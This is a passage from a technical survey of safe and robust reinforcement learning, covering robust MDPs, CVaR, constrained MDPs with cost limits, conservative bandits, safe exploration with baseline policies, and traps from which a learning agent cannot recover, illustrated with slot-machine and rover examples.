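*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) presents an algorithm for problems too large for tables. It uses a set of candidate functions, such as neural networks, that predict robust values. In each episode, the algorithm picks the remaining candidate that predicts the highest value from the starting state and follows its policy. It then discards candidates that fit the accumulated data badly. Other functions predict the solution to the minimisation over environments, so the algorithm doesn't have to solve it separately for every state and action.

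The regret bound grows as √K and depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension instead of the number of states. This dimension is roughly the number of times a new policy can produce an error that could not be predicted from earlier data. The paper assumes that every next state in the worst environment is also possible in training. The chain of coin flips meets this condition and is small enough to fit in a table, so it contradicts this bound too. The dimension measures how hard it is to fit values in the states the agent visits in training, which gives little information about states it almost never visits.

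Robust learning is even harder with several agents, because the next state depends on all of their actions. Farhat and colleagues prove that regret can be at least of order √(JK), where J is the number of joint actions, even if training covers every state that occurs in the worst environment. Five agents with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

### CVaR as a robust problem

CVaR can be read both as a measure of bad luck in a known environment and as a worst case over environments. In the second reading, it is the lowest expected return that an adversary, like the one in Rigter and colleagues' method, can cause without making any outcome more than 1/τ times as likely. For the gamble with τ = 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of a zero from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the CVaR from the threshold formula.

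*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar et al., 2015) extends this equivalence to MDPs. The worst environment may multiply the transition probabilities by different factors at every step, but the product of these factors along any trajectory can't exceed 1/τ. If it doubles the probability of a bad transition early in the episode, the product of the later factors after that transition can be at most half of 1/τ. Iterated CVaR instead applies the limit of 1/τ to each step separately, as a rectangular uncertainty set does.

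With τ = 0.5, a shared budget can double the probability of 60 heads in a row only once, from 2^(−60) to 2^(−59). A fresh budget doubles the probability of each head from 1/2 to 1, so the agent reaches the fork with certainty.

This helps to explain why the two criteria need such different amounts of exploration. Under a shared budget, the visitation ratio (how many times as likely a state can become as in training) is at most 1/τ. Under fresh budgets, it can reach 1/τ^(H−1). The earlier lower bounds, √(AK/τ) for static CVaR and √(AK/τ^(H−1)) for iterated CVaR, contain the square roots of these limits. He et al. prove their √(CK) rate only for sets with separate changes at each step, but the same reasoning fits both cases.

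Lu and colleagues' assumption has a similar interpretation. If the lowest value of any next state is zero, the minimum over a total variation set of radius ρ equals

(1 − ρ) × CVaR of the next state's value, with τ = 1 − ρ.

In the example with eight successes in ten attempts, the worst 90% of outcomes average 0.778, and 0.9 × 0.778 gives the earlier value of 0.7. CVaR can make a state up to 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely at each step, but the factor of 1 − ρ reduces its value by the same proportion, so rare states never become important. Lu and colleagues use this cancellation to learn iterated CVaR directly when each reward counts for at most τ times as much as the one before. With τ = 0.9 this is ordinary discounting, but with τ = 0.05 each reward would count for at most a twentieth as much as the last.

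Entropic risk has a robust counterpart as well. He and colleagues study a version in which the environment can change by any amount, but the score rises by c times the KL divergence from training, which makes large changes unattractive to an adversary. The worst-case value of the next state, V, is then

−c ln E[exp(−V/c)],

which is entropic risk with β = −1/c. ORBIT's bonus for this version contains a factor of c·e^(H/c), much like the factor in the entropic algorithms.

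### Are robust policies too cautious?

An agent can be cautious about its environment and still explore. The maximin learner never tries the unknown machine because it assumes the worst about everything it doesn't yet know. In OPROVI-TV and ORBIT, the learner assumes the worst only about how deployment differs from training, and it is optimistic about everything it could find out in training.

The objection is stronger against the final policy. Suppose a robot can take a long route of 20 moves for a reward of 1 or a short route of 2 moves for a reward of 0.2. Every move succeeds in training, but in the worst environment with ρ = 0.1, each move has a 10% chance of ending in a pit. The robust value is 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 for the long route and 0.9² × 0.2 ≈ 0.16 for the short one. The robust policy therefore takes the short route and gives up 80% of the reward if deployment matches training. The long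 route's robust value is so low because rectangularity, which makes planning easy, also assumes that every move can become dangerous at once. If only one move on the long route became dangerous, that route would still be worth 0.9.

Experiments by He and colleagues show that this caution is worthwhile if the designer expects a large change between training and testing, but can lower performance if the change is small. In a simulated problem with three steps and five states, the ordinary policy's performance fell sharply as the test environment moved away from training, while the robust policies' performance changed less. But the perturbation had to exceed 0.6 before all the robust policies beat the ordinary one. On the frozen lake, the robust policies did better in most of the test environments.

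A designer can reduce this loss by choosing a set that matches the expected errors. If the simulator includes every kind of failure, but possibly at the wrong frequencies, a limit on relative changes is enough. The long route then keeps its full value of 1, because none of its moves fails in training. Total variation works better if the real world may contain failures that the simulator lacks, but then training alone may not teach the robot to recover from them.

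## Limits on expected cost while learning

A robust policy gives up reward to be safe because a single score covers both performance and danger. A designer can instead measure danger separately and limit it. In a constrained MDP, every action has a cost as well as a reward, and the aim is to maximise expected return while keeping the expected total cost of an episode within a limit. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that must not brake or accelerate too often, for the comfort of its passengers.

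For the slot machines, let the cost be 1 when a pull pays nothing and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.05. Gamble has an expected cost of 0.1 and steady has none, so the best policy is again the half-and-half mix, with a mean of 0.61.

The optimal policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomise, whereas an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't. The usual Bellman equation also fails, because the cost an agent can incur in one state depends on the cost it expects to incur in all the others. A planner can instead work with the expected number of visits to each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are weighted sums of these numbers, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve.

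The limit applies only to an average, so a policy that exactly meets the 5% limit still fails about once in 20 pulls. *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan, 2020) limits each arm's conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead.

### Three promises

An algorithm can promise a safe final policy, a small total violation during learning, or no violating policy in any episode.

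If only the final policy matters, the learner can break the limit any number of times during training. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which lets the final policy exceed the limit by a small margin, from strict feasibility, which doesn't. With a margin of 0.01, the relaxed version allows a policy that plays gamble 60% of the time. Under the strict version, the learner has to stay a little inside the limit to allow for errors in its estimates. If the final policy is to play gamble 45% of the time, for a mean of 0.599, the learner must first establish that gamble fails at most 11.1% of the time. With an observed failure rate of 10%, a one-sided 95% Hoeffding bound requires about 12,000 pulls of gamble to do this, including about 1,200 failures, which is no problem in a simulator.

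Total violation is the sum, over all K episodes, of the amount by which the expected cost of the learner's policy exceeds the limit. Even if this sum grows only as √K, early episodes can be far over the limit.

The strictest guarantee is no violation in any episode. It requires every policy the learner plays to meet the limit, including the first, which is chosen with almost no information. The guarantee can hold only with high probability, because the algorithm's confidence intervals occasionally exclude the true values.

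### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

The meaning of a bound on total violation depends on whether episodes below the limit count as negative violations. Suppose a learner alternates between gamble and steady, so that its expected cost is 0.05 above the limit in one episode and 0.05 below it in the next. After 1,000 episodes, the signed total is zero, but the total is 25 if only the excesses count.

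A learner that tosses a fair coin before each round also has 50 expected failures, but no violation by either count. If each round is a different patient, the coin gives every patient a 5% chance of failure, while alternation gives half of them a 10% chance and the others none. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that a learner with zero signed violation can still keep offsetting unsafe episodes with overly safe ones. But if the total of the excesses grows more slowly than K, violation is guaranteed to be low in most episodes.

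Lagrangian methods, which are popular because they need little computation, tend to produce this alternation. They maximise reward minus a multiplier times cost, and raise the multiplier whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit. Gamble earns 0.22 more reward than steady and incurs 0.1 more cost, so the two are equally good when the multiplier is 2.2. The learner always plays gamble when the multiplier is lower and always plays steady when it is higher. The multiplier can settle around 2.2 while the policy keeps switching between the two machines.

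In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) could bound only the signed violation of their Lagrangian algorithms, in which episodes below the cost limit offset episodes above it. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) found a Lagrangian algorithm for which regret and violation both grow as √K over K episodes, without this offsetting.

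The swings also appear in simulations. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) compares a new method with an older one for controlling a quadrotor and a building, averaging over 10 runs. The older method's price started at zero, so it exceeded the limit at first, which kept its early regret low. Later, its policy crossed the limit about 4 times as often as the new method's on the quadrotor and 9 times as often in the building. Swings above the limit added to the violation, and swings below it added to the regret.

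### Optimism about reward and cost

Efroni and colleagues' main algorithm, OptCMDP, extends optimism to costs. Before each episode, it finds, among the constrained MDPs compatible with the data, the one whose optimal policy performs best, and plays that policy. In practice, it uses the lowest plausible cost of each action.

Suppose the learner knows everything about the machines except how often gamble fails, and the observed failure rate stays at 10%. With the same 95% bounds as before, the lower bound on gamble's failure rate stays below 5% for about 600 pulls. Until then, the learner plays gamble every time and has about 60 failures, when the limit allows 30. It also earns 0.72 per pull, more than the best safe policy, which is why Efroni and colleagues don't let rewards above the safe optimum offset later regret. As the lower bound rises, the learner plays steady more often. After 2,400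 pulls of gamble, the bound is 7.5%, so the learner plays gamble two-thirds of the time.

Regret and violation, both without cancellation, are at most of order

S√(AH⁴K),

up to logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. The linear program has about S²AH variables, which is 2 million for 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. A second version puts all the uncertainty into a bonus and needs only about SAH variables, or 20,000. The terms that don't grow with K are much larger for this version.

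This kind of learner does not need to start with a safe policy. It learns which actions are too costly by taking them. That is acceptable for a taxi company with a fuel budget, but not for a hospital with a limit on deaths.

### Pessimism about cost

To avoid violations from the start, the learner has to use the highest plausible cost instead. It must then assume that an untried machine may fail every time. Without a known safer option, it could not act, so these algorithms need a baseline policy that meets the limit with some slack.

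S-OPS, from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024), tosses a weighted coin before each episode to choose between the baseline and a more promising policy. The largest safe share for the promising policy is

slack / (upper bound on its cost − baseline's cost).

With steady as the baseline, the slack is 0.05. Before the learner has any data, the upper bound on gamble's failure rate is 1, so it can play gamble in 5% of rounds. After 10 failures in 100 pulls, the one-sided 95% Hoeffding bound is 0.1 + √(ln 20/200), or about 0.22, so the learner can play gamble in about 22% of rounds. This share approaches the true optimum of 50% slowly.

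If the baseline fails 4% of the time, the slack is 0.01 and the first share is 0.01/0.96, or about 1%. The table shows how the shares change if gamble's observed failure rate is always 10%. A full algorithm needs somewhat wider bounds, because they must hold in all rounds at once.

| Pulls of gamble so far | Optimistic share of gamble, steady as the alternative | Pessimistic share, baseline never fails | Pessimistic share, baseline fails 4% of the time |
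|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 36% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 45% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% | 17% |

The optimistic learner pulls gamble too often at first, violating the limit until its share of pulls comes down to the right level. The pessimistic learner starts with too few pulls, so it loses reward and collects data more slowly. If it updates its bound after every pull of gamble, it needs about 660 rounds to collect 100 such pulls with steady as its baseline, and about 2,900 with the baseline that fails 4% of the time.

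### Two kinds of optimism and one of pessimism

Pessimism about cost discourages exactly the actions that the learner needs to try. Bura and colleagues' algorithm DOPE counteracts this with two kinds of optimism:

1. It plays only the baseline for a fixed number of episodes.
2. In every later episode, it adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each action, which is larger for actions it has rarely tried.
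3. It adds a bonus to the reward of the same actions. The bonus is proportional to 1/slack, so it is large when the cost limit leaves little room.
4. It chooses the policy and the plausible transition probabilities that together give the highest return, subject to the penalised cost staying within the limit.

The transitions chosen in step 4 could make a dangerous policy look safe, but the penalty is large enough to cover that error too. So with high probability, every policy DOPE uses meets the limit.

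The baseline phase is needed because the penalty also applies to the baseline, so at first there might be no policy that passes the test. In the slot-machine example, a learner that re-estimated the baseline's failure rate would need about 600 pulls to show that steady fails less than 5% of the time, and about 15,000 to show the same for the baseline that fails 4% of the time. Reducing the slack to a fifth multiplies the number of pulls by 25. For DOPE, the phase lasts about S²AH⁴/slack² episodes, which seems wasteful because DOPE receives the baseline's expected cost as an input. S-OPS uses that number directly and starts exploring in the first episode.

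DOPE's regret is at most of order

(SH³/slack) · √(AK).

Bura and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. At each of the 10 steps in an episode, the player chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, with probability 0.1. It must keep the buffer from running empty while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The baseline used it once per episode on average, leaving a slack of 4. Even with that much slack, the formula for the length of the baseline phase gives about 550,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

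Over 20 runs, DOPE never violated the limit, and its regret began to level off after the baseline phase. An earlier pessimistic algorithm, OptPess-LP, was also safe but kept returning to the baseline for so long that its regret was still growing linearly. OptCMDP learned fastest but violated the limit by a large amount.

### The price of a small slack

The coin-tossing rule explains why regret grows as the slack d shrinks. If a policy's upper cost bound exceeds the limit by e, each episode with that policy must be balanced by e/d baseline episodes, because the expected cost of a baseline episode is only d below the limit. For an untried machine, e is 0.95, so balancing one pull takes 19 baseline rounds when d is 0.05 and 95 when d is 0.01.

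S-OPS explores with policies that would meet the limit if costs were as low as the data allow, so the excess e comes entirely from the learner's uncertainty. This excess shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and adds up to order √K over K episodes. The learner therefore runs the baseline for about √K/d extra episodes.

The original analysis of S-OPS gave a worse bound of √K/d² when d is below 1. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (October 2026) proved that the dependence on 1/d is linear, as the balancing argument suggests. The earlier proof added up the excess e over all episodes, but the learner plays the uncertain policy in only some of them. Weighting each excess by how often the learner plays that policy removes a factor of 1/d. The result holds even if rewards change arbitrarily between episodes,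 as long as costs and transitions follow fixed probabilities.

A poor baseline need not hold the learner back forever. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a safer baseline. It picks the policy that might have the largest slack, tries it as often as the coin-tossing rule allows, and stops when even a pessimistic estimate of the slack is at least half the largest slack that still seems possible. It then runs S-OPS with the new baseline. If ρ is the largest slack of any policy, its regret is at most of order

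√K/ρ + 1/(dρ),

ignoring the size of the problem and logarithms. Suppose the learner starts with the baseline that fails 4% of the time and has to discover that steady never fails. Then d is 0.01 and ρ is 0.05. Over a million episodes, √K/d is 100,000, while the new bound is 20,000 + 2,000.

No algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on either term by more than logarithmic factors. As an example for the first term, a high-paying machine might fail either 5% or 5.1% of the time, and a million rounds are barely enough to tell which. A safe learner must allow for the higher rate, so it has to play the steady machine in about 2% of rounds, or 20,000 times, even if the high-paying machine is within the limit. The second term comes from the search for a better baseline. When two candidates look alike and one is dangerous, a safe learner can try them in only about a fraction d/ρ of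 episodes. Each trial gives about ρ² units of evidence, so the learner collects only about dρ units per episode.

Without a known safe policy, the learner cannot avoid some violation, but it can confine it to the beginning. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner may violate the limit during an initial estimation phase, but with high probability every later policy is safe, so the total violation stops growing when that phase ends.

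### A limit at every step

An average limit lets the agent offset a dangerous action with safe ones later in the episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) instead limits the expected cost of each action. With a limit of 5%, gamble is forbidden, even as part of a mixture with other actions.

An action is safe if its own expected cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. The agent can find the safe actions by working backwards from the last step. The SVAE algorithm does this using the lowest plausible costs and the next states it has seen so far. It rules out an action only when the evidence is strong, so it needs no baseline but violates the limit while it learns. The total violation is at most of order H√(SAK), up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that grows only logarithmically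 with K. If every action that breaks the cost limit does so by at least Δ, the first term falls to SAH/Δ, again up to logarithmic factors.

How hard it is to rule out an unsafe action depends on why it is unsafe. For an action that costs too much, the difficulty is 1/(excess cost)², which is 400 for gamble. For an action that is cheap but can lead to a state with no safe action, it is the difficulty of recognising that state divided by the probability of reaching it. If the action leads to a state where gamble is the only option with probability 0.01, the difficulty is 400/0.01 = 40,000. Let C be the sum of these difficulties over all unsafe actions in states that a safe policy can reach. SVAE's regret is at most of order

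√(SAHK · V) + S√(AH³ · min(K, C)),

up to logarithms and a term that barely grows with K, where V is the largest variance of the return under any safe policy.

The first term shows that a safety limit can make learning easier. Once the learner has ruled out gamble, only steady remains, and its payoff never varies. More generally, if the limit removes every action with unpredictable results, V is zero and regret on a fixed problem grows only as a power of log K. SVAE uses the observed variance to reduce its bonus for rewards but not its margin for costs, because an action with a rare but very high cost shows no variance until that cost first occurs.

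### A share of the baseline's reward

The limit can also apply to reward instead of a separate cost. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) considers a company that experiments with its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below the current site's revenue at any time. The learner's total expected reward must always be at least 1 − α times what the baseline (the current site) would have earned, with α = 0.1 in this example.

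Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats the difference as a budget. With steady as the baseline, the firm must average at least 0.45 per round, so each pull of steady adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried machine might pay nothing and use up 0.45. The learner therefore pulls steady nine times before it first tries gamble. After that, it pulls the machine that UCB selects whenever a pessimistic estimate of the budget stays above zero, and pulls steady otherwise.

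The restriction soon disappears. If gamble's observed average is 0.72, the 95% lower bound on its mean rises above 0.45 after 21 pulls, and each further pull of gamble adds to the budget. The learner needs only about 35 pulls of steady in total, which lose about 8 in expected reward. Under the 5% limit on failures, by contrast, gamble can never make up more than half of the pulls.

The regret bounds differ in the same way. Over T rounds with A arms, Conservative UCB's regret is at most of order √(AT) + A/(αμ), up to logarithms, where μ is the baseline's mean reward. Wu and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The safety constraint adds a fixed amount to this regret, whereas a limit on a separate cost multiplies the √K term by 1/ρ. The effects differ because in Conservative UCB a better arm improves both the objective and the budget. With a separate cost, the best policy often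 lies exactly at the limit, so uncertainty about cost forces the learner to choose a more cautious policy.

How the budget works depends on what it counts:

- Wu and colleagues' guarantee uses expected rewards. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives, so a run of bad luck also uses up the budget.
- In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026), the expected reward must reach the required share in each round, so the learner can't save up for a risky trial. With unrelated arms it could never try gamble on its own. In linear bandits, rewards depend on shared features, so safe arms also provide information about the others.
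- In an MDP, returning to the baseline policy may not rebuild the budget at once, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. The agent may first have to get back from wherever its exploration took it.

Efroni and colleagues object that conservative algorithms perform poorly in practice because they take so long to build a budget. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with five arms and α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret came close to ordinary UCB's only after many rounds.

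### Safe exploration with neural networks

The methods so far rely on tables of visit counts or a small number of arms. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) applies the same combination of optimism and pessimism to robots with continuous movements. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, called the prior, that was trained in a simulator or on old data. SOOPER also trains several neural networks to predict the effect of each action and, like ORAC, uses the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty.

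During a real episode, SOOPER checks each action before the robot takes it. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic prediction of the remaining cost if the robot took this action and then followed the prior. If the total reaches the limit, the prior takes over. Between episodes, SOOPER trains a new policy inside its learned model, where it can do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the prior would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would still collect. The new policy therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior when it can safely do better. It also explores, because it receives a bonus for actions on which the networks' predictions differ.

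Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, all starting from the same prior. Like SOOPER, SAILR falls back on a safe policy. The other two methods don't guarantee safety during learning.

| Test | Violations by SOOPER | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the prior's training | None | As good as or better than every rival that stayed within the limit |
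| Balancing a pole on a cart from 64 × 64 pixel images | None | Near the best possible |
| Steering to a goal, with a prior trained on 2 million recorded steps | None | Higher than all three rivals |
| A real remote-controlled race car avoiding three tyres | None | About twice the prior's |

The race car experiment is the most persuasive, because the car had delays and noise that no simulator reproduces exactly, and the result held on average over five training runs. But "no violations" means that the average cost stayed within the limit, so single episodes could still exceed it. In most of the tests, Wendl and colleagues estimated this average from batches of 128 episodes.

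The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the prior is at least as safe as the best policy from every state the robot might reach, and that the model has reliable error estimates. Using disagreement between networks to estimate error doesn't ensure that the estimates are reliable.

SOOPER's check can also be stricter than the limit it enforces. On the slot machines, it would predict a cost of 0.1 for every pull of gamble, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, and switch to steady each time. It would never pull gamble half the time, which is optimal for an average limit, however accurate its predictions were. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret against the best policy for an average limit grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but this example suggests that the result needs a further condition. For a robot near obstacles, the stricter rule may be preferable, since a safe episode doesn't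 repair the damage from an unsafe one.

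## Harm that cannot be undone

Baseline policies and cost limits work partly because each new episode starts afresh, however badly the last one went. Most regret bounds rely on an assumption of this kind. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual forms: either the environment resets the agent at the start of each episode, as UCB-VI requires, or the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then make up for any mistake by doing well later.

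In many real systems, some mistakes can't be undone. A helicopter that crashes while learning to hover can't try again, and a rover may drive into a crater too steep to climb out of. A trap is a state, or a set of states, from which the agent can never get back to good outcomes. Without resets, the loss from a trap keeps growing for as long as the agent would otherwise have earned reward. Optimism increases the danger because the bonus is largest for actions the agent has never tried, including the one that leads into the trap.

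### Two unlabelled buttons

Suppose an agent must press one of two identical buttons, and its first press is final. One button gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other ends all reward. If the agent presses the left button with probability p, it loses all reward with probability p if the left button is bad and 1 − p if the right button is bad. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, so in one of the two possible worlds every learner has an expected regret of at least half the number of steps, or 500,000 over a million steps. No strategy has a better worst case than tossing a coin. In an ordinary bandit with the same payoffs, the agent could identify the worthless arm with one pull and keep its regret to at most 1.

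An option to wait doesn't solve the problem. If waiting gives a reward of 0.5 per step, an agent that never presses a button gets 0.5 less per step than one that always presses the good button. A maximin learner would still wait forever.

Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Any useful guarantee for environments that may contain traps must therefore rely on knowledge the agent didn't gain by trying actions itself.

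### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a much weaker goal than low regret leads to disaster. They consider every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired accuracy. Such an environment may change over time and never restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent discounts later rewards, and a policy's value is scaled so that receiving the maximum reward forever is worth 1.

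An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its policy's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero. Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current position. An agent that has pressed a button that permanently ends all reward therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could earn anything from there. Sublinear regret is more demanding, since it compares the agent's reward with what it could have earned from the beginning.

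The theorem assumes "no heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching 1. Under this assumption, any event you can name will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often in which a fixed course of action, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for having no further opportunity to destroy itself. A similar theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but for them an event is accessible only if the situation recurs in a positive fraction of all steps.

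The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps coming to a cliff but jumps only ten times. A second world could be identical to the real one until the eleventh jump, then give the maximum reward forever. This world is also computable, so the agent must become nearly optimal there too. But without an eleventh jump it has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way and never collects the reward, which contradicts its optimality. The same argument applies to any finite number of jumps, so an agent that always has access to the cliff must jump infinitely often. If each jump destroys it with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n jumps is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If ε is one in a million, this bound falls below one half after about 693,000 jumps. The theorem doesn't cover how long that many jumps would take.

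The no-heaven premise matters because an agent that already receives nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from another jump. The premise is mild. It holds in an environment where the agent can never do better than 0.99 per step, and in one with occasional maximum rewards. A designer could break it by giving the agent full reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues note that this would basically freeze the agent's policy. The three main agents known to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments keep trying everything even when the premise is false.

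The word "incapacitated" can be misleading. A chess program has no way to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody would call it incapacitated. They argue that the word fits an advanced agent in the real world, where even a pen can be dangerous. Still, the theorem allows for a good outcome in which someone removes every danger.

The theorem also does not apply to an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a prior probability of 1/2 that it never gives a reward. The agent maximises expected reward with a discount factor of 0.9. Trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile, since it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability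 that it will ever give a reward drops to 1/103, and the agent never tries it again, even if the rewards would start at step 1,000. Whether a Bayesian agent of this kind avoids real dangers depends on how well its prior describes them.

### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use a prior belief about the environment to keep the agent out of traps. They call an exploration policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time could follow some return policy that brings it home with probability at least δ. Similarly, a novice pilot might fly a model helicopter low enough that it can always land.

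An agent can know that a way back exists and still fail to return. Suppose a valley has two paths out, one leading home and the other over a cliff, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whichever path it picks, it has only a 1/2 chance of getting home. Averaging the possible environments can also mislead the agent, because it again confuses ignorance with chance. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be always open or always locked. In the average environment, the gate opens on half of all attempts, so a patient agent would almost certainly get through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of waiting forever.

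Finding δ-safe policies exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof uses 3SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Moldovan and Abbeel turn each condition into a stage with three doors on the agent's way home. A door opens only if its part of the condition is true, and the agent considers all combinations of values equally likely. The agent has some chance of getting home only if at least one combination satisfies every condition. With 50 variables, there are about 10^15 combinations to check. Strictly, the proof shows that checking a given policy is hard, because the agent could always stay at home and be safe.

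The practical algorithm uses the average environment but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain transition. The resulting estimate is never higher than the true probability of return, so the agent may reject a safe plan but never accepts an unsafe one, provided that its belief is right. The algorithm first calculates the best return policy and then, among the policies that meet the limit, looks for the one with the highest exploration bonus.

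Moldovan and Abbeel tested this on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
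|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it explored less than the rover under even the strictest limit in the table. A limit of 100% left the rover no safe way to explore. The risks can also add up, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. If 100 plans each carried an independent 2% risk, the rover would have a 13% chance of avoiding every trap.

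The agent never explores places that it can enter but probably not leave, even if they would be excellent places to stay. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent's belief is wrong, for example because the map shows a gentle slope where there is a steep one.

### Growing a known safe set

The rover can judge a slope before driving down it because it sees the surrounding terrain. Other methods infer the safety of an untried action from similar actions already tried. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for bandit problems. It starts with a few settings known to be safe, such as cautious doses of a drug, and tests a new setting only if a pessimistic estimate of its result is above a safety threshold.

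Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, a known setting scores 0.8, and the score can change by at most 0.1 per unit. All settings within 3 units must then be safe. If the learner tests a setting 3 units away and it scores 0.7, the safe set grows by another 2 units. Growth stops where the score approaches the threshold, so the learner never finds a better region on the far side of a dangerous one. If the score can really change by 0.3 per unit, a setting 3 units away may score −0.1, but the learner would still treat it as safe and test it.

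In 2016, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues extended the idea to MDPs, where the agent must also be able to reach a new state and get back from it. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, point out that this method assumes deterministic transitions and explores as much as possible instead of looking for reward. Their algorithm, ASE, drops both restrictions. They compare ASE to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope just above the ground before crossing between two tall buildings.

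The agent knows which actions cause immediate harm but not which ones lead to harm later. An algorithm is Safe-PAC-MDP if it meets two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

- It never takes a harmful action, however long it runs.
- The number of steps at which it does more than ε worse than the best safe policy is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε, 1/δ and a few similar quantities.

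The best safe policy uses only actions from which the agent can certainly return to its starting region. Allowing a small risk of harm at every step would not satisfy the first condition, because harm would become almost certain over a long enough run.

The guarantee requires a good deal of outside knowledge. The agent starts with a safe region in which it can move freely, and the full safe region must be connected. The agent must be able to travel between safe states in a reasonable time, because it may have to go far to practise. Roderick and colleagues say that a random walk equally likely to move forwards or backwards would break this condition, but such a walk takes on the order of n² steps to cover a distance of n. Travel time grows exponentially only if every action tends to push the agent backwards.

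The agent also knows a number τ such that every possible transition has a probability of at least τ. The earlier result that no number of successes can prove a failure impossible then no longer applies, because a possible failure cannot be arbitrarily rare.

Finally, the agent knows how similar any two actions are. For every action on the way back from the edge of its safe region, there must be a similar action inside the region whose transition probabilities differ by at most τ/4 in total. Any harmful outcome that has a probability of at least τ under the first action must then also be possible under the similar one, where the agent can discover it safely.

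ASE makes an optimistic plan, as UCB-VI does, but follows it only if every action on the way is known to be safe. Otherwise, it tries similar actions inside the safe region until it can tell whether the plan's uncertain actions are safe. In a simple platform game and a grid world with dangerous cells, ASE never reached a dangerous state. An ordinary optimistic algorithm reached an average of 83 dangerous states in the game and 85 in the grid world. The guarantee is far from practical, because with 100 states and an effective horizon of 60 steps, the proof requires more than a billion trials of some actions, ignoring constants.

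ASE never visits a safe region if it can't return from it, or if it can't learn about the region's dangers from similar but harmless situations. If the similarity measure is too strict, the safe region stops growing and the agent may keep a poor policy forever. If the measure is too loose, or τ is too high, the agent may take a dangerous action before it has learned enough to do so safely.

### A model with bounded error

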